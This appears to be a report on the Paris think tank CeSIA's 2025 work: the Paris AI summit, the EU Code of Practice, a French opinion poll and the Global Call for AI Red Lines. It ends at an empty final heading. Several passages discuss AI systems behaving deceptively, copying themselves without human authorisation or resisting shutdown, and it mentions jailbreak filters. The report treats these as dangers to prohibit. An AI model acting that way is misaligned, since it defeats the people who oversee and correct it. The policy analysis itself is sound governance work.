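# CeSIA in 2025: the EU Code of Practice, the French press and the Global Call for AI Red Lines

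## CeSIA and the Paris summit of February 2025

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), or French Center for AI Safety, is a small Paris think tank, started in 2024, that works on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Over the next year it argued for its views in the French press and advised on the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document of 10 July 2025 that sets out how providers of the models behind chatbots can meet their duties under EU law. In September 2025 it launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly with The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley. The Global Call asks governments to agree on absolute prohibitions for AI by the end of 2026.

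This work followed the AI Action Summit, which France hosted on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit was the third in a series of international meetings on AI, and France shifted the focus of the series from safety to adoption and investment. Many people worried about AI risk saw the summit as a defeat.

### From training camps to a think tank

CeSIA grew out of courses and training camps in AI safety. Its executive director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, ran the AI safety unit of the French association EffiSciences from 2022 to 2024. According to his CV, in those years he founded ML4Good, a programme of AI safety training camps, and began teaching a course on AI safety at ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay, two leading French universities. By late 2024, when CeSIA announced its launch on the forum LessWrong, organisers had repeated the ten-day camp more than ten times in Europe and beyond. The announcement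 gives March 2024 as the centre's founding date, but according to the founders' appeal for donations on Manifund, a site that funds small projects, EffiSciences established it in May.

That appeal set out a first-year budget of about $338,000, nearly two-thirds of it for salaries. A commenter asked whether advocacy, technical research and training were too much for such a small group. Florent Berthet, who runs operations, answered that the activities supported one another and that more than fifteen volunteers were helping, but acknowledged that the centre might have to narrow its focus. By the end of 2024, CeSIA had eight employees and three freelancers, and its funders included Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its staff list named Charles Martinet as head of policy and Vincent Corruble, who teaches at Sorbonne University, as scientific director. Segerie's CV,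 from 2026, lists a team of seven.

CeSIA describes its mission as "fostering a culture of AI safety" through education and information. Its founders think AI safety is fundamentally a coordination problem, and that technical solutions will stall if politicians and the public don't understand what they are for. CeSIA therefore does both public outreach and technical work. It advised French YouTubers, one of whose videos passed three million views. It also built BELLS, a benchmark for the filters that companies place around chatbots to catch jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety rules). Every filter tested detected less than 34.2% of the jailbreaks in at least one set.

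France was a sensible place to try this. Mistral is based there, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI have offices there, and the French government had voiced serious reservations about the EU's AI law during its negotiation.

### Thresholds, red lines and the AI Act

That law, the AI Act of 2024, puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because those models pose what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission can demand documentation, have models evaluated and order corrections. As a last resort, it can impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, as CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* ("Fasten your seatbelts") explains.

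A risk threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes between the two kinds. A company can name a capability, such as a certain level of skill at hacking, beyond which it considers a model too dangerous. Or it can set a limit on the risk itself, for example that a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues consider limiting the risk itself more principled, but it requires someone to estimate that likelihood, which is hard.

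An AI red line is stricter than a threshold because it prohibits a specific use or behaviour of AI under all circumstances, whereas a developer who reaches a threshold can often add safeguards and carry on. Segerie and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell explained the idea in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, published on the policy site of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Some red lines restrict how people use AI. For example, a ban on mass surveillance of public spaces applies to whoever would deploy the system, even if the system is capable of it. Others restrict how the system behaves, so its developer must build it to refuse help with a biological weapon no matter who asks or how cleverly. The AI Act already contains red lines on use, including bans on public social scoring and subliminal manipulation.

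Segerie and Russell concede that red lines on behaviour can be hard to define. It is possible to identify when an AI system has copied itself without human approval, but "power-seeking" is much harder to define, since a system that gathers computing resources to finish a harmless task might count too.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

The summit series began in November 2023 with a meeting on safety at Bletchley Park in England. At the second meeting, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would identify risk thresholds for the most advanced models. Sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. The signatories agreed to assess their models for severe risks and to set thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Each company would publish a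 safety framework describing which risks it tests for and what it will do at each threshold. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

The strength of that last promise depends entirely on where the threshold is set, and the law firm Freshfields noted in *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* that each company would decide this for itself. A company could keep its word by setting a threshold so high that no model would ever reach it. It could also publish nothing, because the commitments were voluntary and nobody could enforce them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the evaluation group METR counted twelve companies with published policies when twenty had signed the commitments, so at least eight signatories had not yet published one.

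The commitments still had value because they produced public documents that outsiders could compare. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor, called them "an important step forward" but added that regulation would obviously have to accompany them. CeSIA has since built its programme on the need for regulation. In *How to prevent AI's 2008 moment*, a 2026 recruitment post, CeSIA said its goal was to build the institutional capacity to replace voluntary commitments with binding ones.

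### Paris changes the subject

The companies had agreed in Seoul to release the details of their thresholds before the next summit, so Paris was the obvious place to check which of them had done so. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the Paris summit as a setback for global risk management. Its main criticism is that the programme included no follow-up with the companies on their Seoul promises.

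The final declaration supports the critics, at least on emphasis. In the text that the Prime Minister of Canada published, the signatories list six priorities, including wider access to AI, innovation, jobs and sustainability. "Safe" appears in a list of adjectives with "open", "inclusive" and "ethical". One short paragraph deals directly with safety. In it, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note the voluntary commitments launched there", and undertake to keep working on AI transparency and on risks to the integrity of information. They don't mention thresholds, although ministers had made them a goal in Seoul nine months earlier. The new projects they announced concern public-interest AI, energy use and the labour market.

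Fifty-eight countries signed the text, including China and India, as did the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States, which has the leading AI companies, and the United Kingdom, which had started the summit series, refused, even though the text was mild. Torchio (2025) called their refusal "not entirely surprising" in *The Paris Summit*, a commentary for the European Policy Centre in Brussels.

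A second RUSI commentary, *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, criticised the summit for "boosterism". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called it a "missed opportunity", according to Wikipedia's article *AI Action Summit*. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*, the political scientist Rob Reich described a major shift in AI governance from risk and safety to opportunity.

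The organisers would not have disputed Reich's description. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism and opportunity, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. His special envoy, Anne Bouverot, said that earlier summits had concentrated on catastrophe and that Paris would broaden the agenda to include AI's effects on jobs and the environment. The organisers' *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* also appealed to concerns about sovereignty, in particular that Europe would come to depend on foreign technology.

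There is a real case for the summit's approach. Most of the countries that signed have no company building frontier models, and for a government in Senegal or Cambodia, access to AI may be more pressing than the safety thresholds of a laboratory in California. AI for Good's *AI Action Summit report* praised the "more pragmatic approach to safety" in Paris, with its preference for tools over rules. Even Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*, which reported fears of a push towards deregulation, found agreement that the summit had made more room for competing visions of AI.

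These are good reasons to add subjects to the agenda, but not to drop the follow-up to Seoul, which would have taken one session and which the companies had agreed to prepare for.

### What CeSIA did around the summit

Segerie's CV lists four things under the Paris summit: a symposium with Bengio and Russell, an official side event, eleven citations in the report of the public consultation, and a contribution to an India–France round table on AI policy at Sciences Po. The CV gives no detail on the round table. There is evidence for the other three, though each looks slightly less significant on closer inspection.

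The symposium took place on 14 October 2024, four months before the summit, according to *Paris AI Safety Symposium* from SCAI, the Sorbonne's AI centre. Bengio spoke on the precautionary principle, Russell on what happens if AI research succeeds, and Dan Nechita, who had led technical negotiations on the AI Act, on geopolitics. CeSIA says it co-organised the event, while Sorbonne Université names Corruble as the organiser and CeSIA as one of three supporting bodies. Both descriptions are fair, since Corruble was also CeSIA's scientific director. CeSIA's account emphasises the panel's "unanimous interest" in red lines, an idea CeSIA took to the UN a year later. The university put the recordings online, so readers can check that claim.

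On 11 February, as part of the summit, CeSIA and Sorbonne University held a side event on AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, and on how they could help build scientific agreement about the risks. SCAI's *Enabling Evidence-Based Policymaking on AI Risks* credits the initiative to CeSIA. The advance notice listed as guests the British institute and, subject to change, its French counterpart and the EU's AI Office. Segerie's CV instead mentions METR, the UN and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. Both lists could be right, but only CeSIA's side has described who came. CeSIA's registration form scheduled the session for one hour, and no public outcome seems to have followed.

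Before the summit, several French institutions and The Future Society consulted more than 10,000 citizens and 200 experts, according to The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite*. The Future Society ran the expert half, and CeSIA submitted a contribution. CeSIA says the final report to the organisers cited its contribution eleven times. That count is the closest thing to a measure of CeSIA's influence, but it is CeSIA's own, and even if accurate it shows only that the people compiling the report found the submission useful. According to Renaissance Numérique (2025), a French digital policy think tank, the consultation had identified risk thresholds and companies' accountability for their commitments as key concerns. The summit's declaration included neither.

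### Research and teaching in 2025

CeSIA's main teaching product in 2025 was the *AI Safety Atlas*, a textbook that grew out of Segerie's courses and that, by his own count, more than 1,000 students have used. It surveys the field and reports no new findings. Besides papers by its own staff and collaborators, CeSIA contributed to two joint works with larger institutions that year. Martinet was lead drafter of *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), which argues that middle-sized powers should pool their resources and build frontier models together, since the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and the EU about 5%. The organisers of the Paris summit had the same concern about sovereignty. The paper also reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the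 United States and China. That count includes a French researcher who has lived in California for twenty years, so it shows how many people have ties to such countries but is weak evidence of how many would move back. Segerie was one of 22 authors of *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which examines where countries like the United States and China could work together without giving each other dangerous capabilities, secrets or chances for sabotage. It concludes that cooperation would be easier on shared protocols and research on verification (checking by an outside body that states or companies keep to an agreed limit) than on shared infrastructure or joint testing of models. For instance, a method for confirming how much computing power a training run used probably teaches a rival nothing about building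 a better model. However, inspectors inside a data centre might learn a good deal about its hardware and security, and a rival who helped design the method could hide a back door in it.

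## The EU Code of Practice and the French press, 2025

The Code of Practice was CeSIA's best chance to influence binding rules in 2025. Companies have the same legal duties under the AI Act whether or not they sign the Code, but signatories can show that they comply by following it, while others must prove their compliance some other way.

### Three drafts and a final text

In autumn 2024, the Commission appointed independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to draft the Code. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) lists Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald as chairs for the chapter on safety and security, with six vice-chairs. CeSIA knew Bengio, who had spoken at the Paris symposium it co-organised, but it had to compete with many others for the drafters' attention. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of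 Practice published* (2025) puts the number of stakeholders in the working groups and workshops at around 1,000.

The drafting schedule was tight. The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, and feedback was due by noon on 28 November, according to the official form reproduced in Communia's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The second draft followed on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025, with written comments due by 30 March. The chairs meant to finish in May but published the final text on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began to apply. If the Code had not been ready by then, the Commission could have imposed common rules of its own, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*.

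### What a company has to do

The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, which in July 2025 meant those trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). According to AI Frontiers, every frontier model at the time exceeded that threshold.

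A company that signs this chapter first writes a safety framework, much as the signatories in Seoul had promised. The first commitment, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, then requires the company to put the framework into practice and keep it up to date. For each model, the company then goes through five steps.

1. **Identify the risks.** Four are compulsory, as a speaker explained in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.
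2. **Analyse them.** The company tests the model. The chapter's annexes list the capabilities to look for, the model's propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances (what its tools and access allow it to do). Light testing continues throughout the model's life, with a full assessment just before release.
3. **Decide whether the risks are acceptable.** The company compares each risk with tiers that it has set in advance. It estimates how far its safeguards lower the risk and leaves a safety margin in case the tests missed something, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General-Purpose AI Code* describes. Then it decides whether to go on developing the model, release it or use it.
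4. **Mitigate.** The company adds safeguards to the model, protects the model and its own infrastructure against theft and intrusion, and keeps checking that these measures work.
5. **Report.** The company sets out its assessment in a model report for the EU's AI Office, and assesses the risks again before it updates the report.

For all five steps, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) will often require signatories to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. This should stop a company from choosing an easy test because it expects to pass.

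### A model that triples the pace of research

The third step is the weak point because Measure 4.1 requires each company to specify its own criteria for acceptable risk. Companies therefore still set their own thresholds, as they did after Seoul.

CeSIA's *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines*, a funding proposal from December 2025, illustrates what can go wrong by contrasting two companies' thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's threshold is a fivefold acceleration and Anthropic's is a twofold one. If each company built a model that tripled the pace of research, Anthropic would have to add safeguards or stop, while OpenAI could carry on as before because its model would be below its threshold. The danger would be the same, and both companies could be following the Code.

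Only a very large safety margin would narrow this gap. For a measured tripling to count as a fivefold acceleration, OpenAI would have to assume that its tests pick up only three-fifths of the true effect.

The two figures are CeSIA's shorthand, and the proposal doesn't give the baseline for either. "Twice as fast" could mean compared with 2020 or with last year, so the real gap between the companies could be wider or narrower than it appears. Companies also revise their frameworks, so a comparison from 2025 may not describe the thresholds in force a year later. The general point doesn't depend on the exact figures, because Measure 4.1 doesn't require companies to choose the same threshold.

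CeSIA wants common thresholds, which the proposal would put in Measure 4.1. If the companies refuse to agree on any, CeSIA would press the AI Office to set them.

The Code still improves on the Seoul commitments, because signatories have to explain their criteria to a regulator that can fine them.

### Too heavy or too weak

Many companies thought the EU was asking too much. According to Slaughter and May, some large providers had said they wouldn't sign the second draft of the Code. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that on 3 July 2025, a week before the final text came out, nearly 50 chief executives asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on parts of the AI Act, including the rules for general-purpose models. They said unclear and overlapping rules could hurt Europe's competitiveness. Gale (2025), in *European companies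 call on EU to delay start of AI Act*, listed Airbus, BNP Paribas, Carrefour and Philips among the companies. These are mostly businesses that buy and use AI, and they objected more to the Act than to the Code.

The Commission kept to its date for the rules on general-purpose models. In 2026, however, the EU postponed the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems by nearly two years, which was closer to what the executives wanted.

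Critics on the other side said the chairs had weakened the text between drafts. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in three of the working groups, told the AI Office that the third draft moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". It objected that companies would have to disclose very little to the public and, according to its *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code as Nobel Laureates Warn*, that assessments of risks to fundamental rights had become optional. Küsters warned in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP* that the influence of large American technology companies could leave the EU with a meaningless document that legitimised what they already did.

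Some of the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act agreed with the critics. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, Benifei (2025) and his fellow negotiators argued that the draft confused how the Act selects models for its stricter rules with what it requires of their providers. The Act selects models by their capabilities, but providers must then address the risks the models actually create, including those to fundamental rights and democracy. The negotiators asked Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, to reject any Code that failed to protect against those risks.

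Their objection applies to the final text too. Harmful manipulation has some bearing on democracy, but discrimination is not among the four compulsory risks.

The Code also had defenders. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. AI Frontiers expected it to push companies towards safer practices.

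Like the rights groups, CeSIA finds the rules too weak, but its complaint is different. In its July 2026 newsletter, it called the duties on providers "decidedly minimal". It pointed out that nobody can sell a pressure cooker in Europe without third-party certification, while AI developers "grade their own homework" against thresholds they set themselves.

CeSIA answered the charge of overregulation by arguing that the Act "imposes nothing on users" and that its obligations apply to only a handful of frontier providers. This fairly describes the rules on systemic risk but not the whole Act, and the chief executives had reason to think that the law concerned them. Businesses that deploy certain AI systems have had their own transparency duties since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

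### What CeSIA contributed to the text

Segerie states in his CV that he contributed to all three rounds of the Code and that the final draft included recommendations "verbatim". CeSIA has made weaker claims elsewhere. In its December 2025 proposal, it described its recommendations as "integrated" into the Code, and in its 2026 recruitment post, it wrote that its contributions had been "incorporated".

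"Verbatim" is the most useful of these words because anyone with the documents could test it. But outsiders can't do that for now, because CeSIA doesn't seem to have published its submissions and none of the three statements identifies a recommendation or a passage. "Final draft" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the third draft of March 2025 or the July text.

CeSIA could settle most of this by publishing its dated comments. Readers could then check whether a sentence missing from one draft appeared in CeSIA's comments on that draft and then in the next draft. Other participants have published their comments. The European consumer organisation BEUC, for instance, posted its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* (2025) two days after the deadline.

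A match would be good evidence but not proof, because several of the roughly 1,000 participants may have proposed the same wording, and the chairs might have been planning the change anyway. Its importance would also depend on which sentence matched. A definition in an annex is a smaller achievement than a change to Measure 4.1, where CeSIA clearly didn't get what it wanted.

### Enforcement from August 2026

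For the first year, the duties existed but the Commission couldn't enforce them. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes this as a grace period in which providers could work with the AI Office to meet the standards.

Most large Western developers signed the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, according to a participant's chronology in *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list. CeSIA's July 2026 newsletter noted that Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, a very large downloadable model, without publishing any safety evaluation. Such a release tests the law better than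 a dispute with a signatory over the details of its framework.

On 9 July 2026, just over three weeks before the grace period ended, CeSIA and six other European organisations sent an open letter to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, calling on the Commission to make full use of its powers over models with systemic risk. According to CERNAI, an institute whose director signed the letter, it was also addressed to Virkkunen. Stuart Russell signed it too, as did Bengio, who had chaired the drafting of the safety chapter, and Benifei, who had helped steer the Act through Parliament.

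The powers took effect on 2 August. Two days earlier, the EU had introduced a new enforcement team, Fortune (2026) reported. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is €15 million rather than 3% of turnover. Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. That is a substantial team, but a small one for supervising every frontier developer that sells in Europe.

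It is unclear whether the Commission is willing to use these powers against large American companies. CeSIA had raised this doubt in the spring in *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA* ("Only 8% of French people want to accelerate AI"), citing the slow and weak penalties the Commission had imposed on digital platforms.

### From adviser to contractor

In 2025 the AI Office also prepared a €9.08 million tender, in six lots, for outside help with monitoring compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Segerie's CV lists CeSIA in the consortium for Lot 4, on harmful manipulation, from 2026 to 2028, with Apart Research, Transluce and EquiStamp, and gives its focus as risk modelling. The CV seems to be the only public source for this. FAR.AI, by contrast, announced its own win and listed all its partners in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act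 CBRN Risk Consortium*.

The budget for Lot 4 was probably modest. According to figures in the LessWrong post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, the first three lots account for €5.6 million, which leaves about €3.5 million for the other three together.

The contract work matters more than the money. Under the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice, contractors develop risk scenarios "as well as corresponding thresholds", build tests that stay private to the Commission, and brief the AI Office on new models and incidents. CeSIA's main complaint about the Code is that companies set their own thresholds. As a contractor, CeSIA can help the regulator develop its own, which may give CeSIA more influence than three rounds of comments did.

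It also means that an adviser on the rules is now paid for work done under them. CeSIA has publicly urged the Commission to enforce the Act, and more enforcement would probably mean more work for evaluators. The July newsletter that called for enforcement didn't mention the contract, but the work may have started later, since the CV dates it only to 2026.

This conflict of interest is milder than that of an auditor paid by the company it audits. The AI companies don't pay CeSIA under this contract, and the Commission decides on any fine. The pool of qualified organisations is also small. EquiStamp works on the weapons lot as well, and the consultancy Technopolis Group helped the AI Office prepare the Code before it won the work on sociotechnical risks. But CeSIA should mention the contract whenever it comments on enforcement.

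### The French press and the OpinionWay poll

CeSIA's record in the French press is easier to trace through coverage by others than through its own op-eds. Segerie's CV names *Le Monde* and *Les Échos* among the outlets that have featured or cited CeSIA, and lists appearances on TF1, the main television channel, and the public radio station France Inter. It gives no title or date for any op-ed by Segerie or his colleagues. The coverage shows that journalists consider CeSIA worth consulting, but they choose what to quote. CeSIA makes its case at greater length in its newsletter, which it publishes in French and English. Arthur Grimonpont runs the newsletter's editorial side.

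The newsletter is also where CeSIA published an opinion poll in spring 2026. The polling company OpinionWay carried it out for CeSIA, which reported these results for France:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed up AI development in France and Europe | 8% |
| Slow it markedly or pause it temporarily | 42% |
| Put safety, rights and ethics first | 62% |
| Put performance and innovation first | 21% |
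| Worried about AI helping to design chemical or biological weapons | 78% |
| Worried about losing control of some AI systems | 75% |

Nearly eight in ten also supported international agreements to ban uses and capabilities of AI that threaten human life or fundamental rights. CeSIA contrasted these views with President Macron's promise at the Paris summit that France and Europe would "accelerate".

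The finding that few respondents wanted to go faster is probably robust. The rest is harder to interpret because CeSIA's article gives no sample size, fieldwork dates or full question wording. The 8% and the 42% add up to half of the respondents. The other half may have wanted to keep the current pace or slow down slightly, or given no opinion. If many were content with the current pace, the country would look much less alarmed than CeSIA's headline implies. The question about international bans also favours supporters of red lines, since few people will defend uses of AI that threaten human life. Asking about a specific ban and its drawbacks would be a harder test of support.

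## The Global Call for AI Red Lines, from the Paris summit to the UN launch

Some of CeSIA's staff thought they could finish the Global Call within ten days of the Paris summit. Segerie expected it to take longer, but later admitted that even his estimate was off by an order of magnitude. The summit closed on 11 February 2025, and the call came out on 22 September, more than seven months later.

The idea of AI red lines predated the Global Call. In March 2024, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award for computer science, joined other scientists in Beijing in calling for red lines in AI development (*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, 2024). Six months before the launch, the World Economic Forum (2025) published the distinction between red lines on use and red lines on behaviour. The Global Call added a deadline and a much wider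 range of supporters.

CeSIA started the project. The campaign's website, Global Call for AI Red Lines, names two lead organisers, Segerie and Niki Iliadis, who directs work on global AI governance at The Future Society. Mark Nitzberg, the executive director of CHAI, appears as an organiser. CeSIA's Arthur Grimonpont drafted the site's long list of questions and answers, which Iliadis and two others revised. CHAI's visible part is smaller and consists of Nitzberg's organising and the support of its founder, Stuart Russell, who signed the call and wrote about red lines with Segerie. The launch press release, Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), mentions 20 partner organisations. There seems to be no public account of how the three organisers divided the work of finding signatories, which probably took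 most of the time.

### What the call demands by the end of 2026

The call, four short paragraphs long, opens with the dangers: engineered pandemics, widespread disinformation, large-scale manipulation of people (including children), threats to national and international security, mass unemployment, and systematic human rights violations. It then warns that some advanced systems have already behaved deceptively and harmfully, yet developers are giving them more autonomy, and that humans will find it harder to keep meaningful control. It proposes "clear and verifiable red lines" that build on existing international frameworks and on companies' voluntary commitments, such as those made in Seoul. The signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make sure they are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

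It is unclear what would satisfy this demand. The French version of the call, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, asks for a "political" agreement, but the English text leaves out that word. The press release warns of what will happen "without binding international rules", and PBS's *Day 3 of the 2025 United Nations General Assembly* (2025) reported that the group wanted a binding agreement.

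The organisers' own plan is more modest than the text that 200 people signed, which demands enforcement by December 2026. In their list of next steps, the year would end with either somebody initiating a General Assembly resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or a group of willing states issuing a ministerial statement to launch negotiations on a treaty. Neither would create an enforcement mechanism, so enforcement could only come later, once states had negotiated and ratified a treaty.

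### The examples

The call doesn't say what the red lines should be. The organisers gave examples on their site and stressed that the campaign endorses none of them in particular, because scientists and diplomats would have to work out the definitions together. These were the examples at the launch:

| Possible red line | Type | What it would prohibit |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear command | Use | Giving AI systems authority over nuclear launches or other critical command decisions |
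| Autonomous weapons | Use | Weapons that kill people without meaningful human control and clear accountability |
| Mass surveillance | Use | Using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring |
| Impersonation | Use | Systems that deceive users into thinking they are dealing with a human |
| Cyberattack | Behaviour | The uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Behaviour | Deploying systems that help people to develop such weapons |
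| Self-replication | Behaviour | Systems that copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation |
| Termination | Behaviour | Systems that people cannot shut down at once if they lose control of them |

Several of these red lines come from existing texts, which helps the organisers argue that agreement is feasible, but the precedents are weaker than the site implies. The site describes the ban on mass surveillance as "adopted by all 193 UNESCO member states", but it is part of a non-binding recommendation. The campaign's example on nuclear weapons also covers other command decisions, whereas the United States and China agreed in 2024 only that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of the weapons. The scientists who met in Beijing support the ban on self-replication, but no government has to follow them.

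The sorting into uses and behaviours is also rough. "Uncontrolled release" appears under behaviours, even though a company, not an AI system, does the releasing. This matters because the two types need different rules. As the World Economic Forum explains, governments would typically enforce a limit on use by punishing people who break it, whereas a limit on behaviour may also require developers to meet design requirements in advance. Governments would prosecute hackers if they treated cyberattack as a use, whereas treating it as a behaviour would require a developer to satisfy a regulator before releasing the model.

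By July 2026 the organisers had added two more uses. The first is using AI that persuades better than human experts to manipulate large populations. The second concerns children's safety and covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material and hidden or manipulative interactions with minors. Here the organisers also call for child-rights assessments before release and monitoring afterwards. The campaign defines a red line as a prohibition, so these procedures don't fit its definition, though they may be good policies.

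The organisers also lengthened the cyberattack entry. Briefly's *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance* quotes the launch version, which had only the phrase about uncontrolled release. The later version covers, at a minimum, tools that let novices trick people out of their passwords on a mass scale, agents that can independently carry out every stage of an attack on well-defended infrastructure, and systems that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. This is an improvement because an evaluator could at least design tests for each item.

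No example addresses mass unemployment, although the call lists it among the dangers. It is hard to imagine one that would.

In the online discussion of the launch, one reader thought the wording on self-replication might ban harmless programs, since evolutionary algorithms (which search for solutions by copying and varying candidates) have replicated inside computers for decades. The reader also worried that the termination rule might cover control systems designed never to switch off. Another reader replied that people can stop any of today's systems by typing a few commands or cutting the power, and that copying within a contained program is nothing like software spreading itself across the internet.

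The reply is right about the danger, but the definition should still draw that distinction. It currently depends entirely on the phrase "explicit human authorisation", which exempts evolutionary algorithms because somebody chose to run them. The phrase would also exempt a company that gave its AI system blanket permission to copy itself.

### Who would check

The organisers propose enforcement at three levels. An international treaty would harmonise the rules, so that a company couldn't avoid them by moving to a laxer country. National governments would write the rules into law, license advanced systems, require safety audits and impose severe penalties. An impartial technical body would develop standard auditing methods and verify that systems from any company or country comply. The model for this body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check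 that countries don't divert material to weapons. According to the Global Call for AI Red Lines, the international network of AI safety institutes is well placed to take on part of this work.

AI red lines are harder to verify than limits on nuclear material. Inspectors can measure uranium, and enriching it takes a large plant. A trained AI model is a file that anyone with access can copy, and it may cross a red line only when given a prompt that nobody has tried yet.

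In *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, Segerie and Russell want developers to prove that a system will stay within the red lines before they deploy it, but concede that for many current language models the developers "probably" can't. Nobody understands how these models work internally well enough to guarantee this with confidence. Even if somebody did, the analysis would probably show that the model *will* cross the line, because developers train it to imitate people, and people do unsafe things. Statistical testing doesn't solve this either, because a low failure rate on ordinary prompts gives little assurance when attackers deliberately search for the prompts that fail.

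Segerie and Russell answer that governments should set the requirement anyway. A company that wants to run a nuclear plant has to show that the chance of an accident is extremely low, whether or not it knows how to build one that safe. AI developers who can't meet the standard would have to design something else.

This position is coherent but very demanding. Taken literally, it would keep most of today's chatbots off the market until somebody invented a different way to build them. The call does not mention this consequence, and some signatories who work at AI companies may not have had it in mind when they endorsed "robust enforcement".

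### The treaty precedents

To show that states can agree on red lines, the organisers cited two Cold War treaties, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1975. They also cited the Montreal Protocol of 1987 on ozone-depleting chemicals, the UN Declaration on Human Cloning of 2005 and the recent High Seas Treaty.

The Biological Weapons Convention is an awkward example because, as a reader pointed out after the launch, it contained no verification measures, and the Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret weapons programme immediately after signing. Some former Soviet biologists later recalled intelligence officers telling them that the Americans were probably cheating too. Without inspections, neither side could show the other that it was complying.

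Segerie replied that the organisers knew this history and had put enforcement and verification into the text because of it. He thought an IAEA for AI that could inspect companies would already help tremendously. He also offered to see whether the site could include a caveat. By July 2026 the site still listed the convention as a success without mentioning the Soviet programme. But it had gained a much better example, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997, whose verification body has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes.

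The organisers had also added the treaties banning landmines and nuclear weapons, which middle-sized countries and campaigners achieved without the largest military powers. These treaties show that such a coalition can write binding law, but the law binds only the countries that join, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban. An AI treaty without the United States and China would not cover most of the companies that build the most capable models.

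Another reader saw a more basic difference, which is that governments negotiated over chemical, biological and nuclear weapons after everyone could see what those weapons did. The worst harms the Global Call warns of haven't happened, and governments may wait until they do. The best counterexample on the list is the cloning declaration, which states adopted before anyone was known to have cloned a human being, but it isn't binding.

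### The launch in New York

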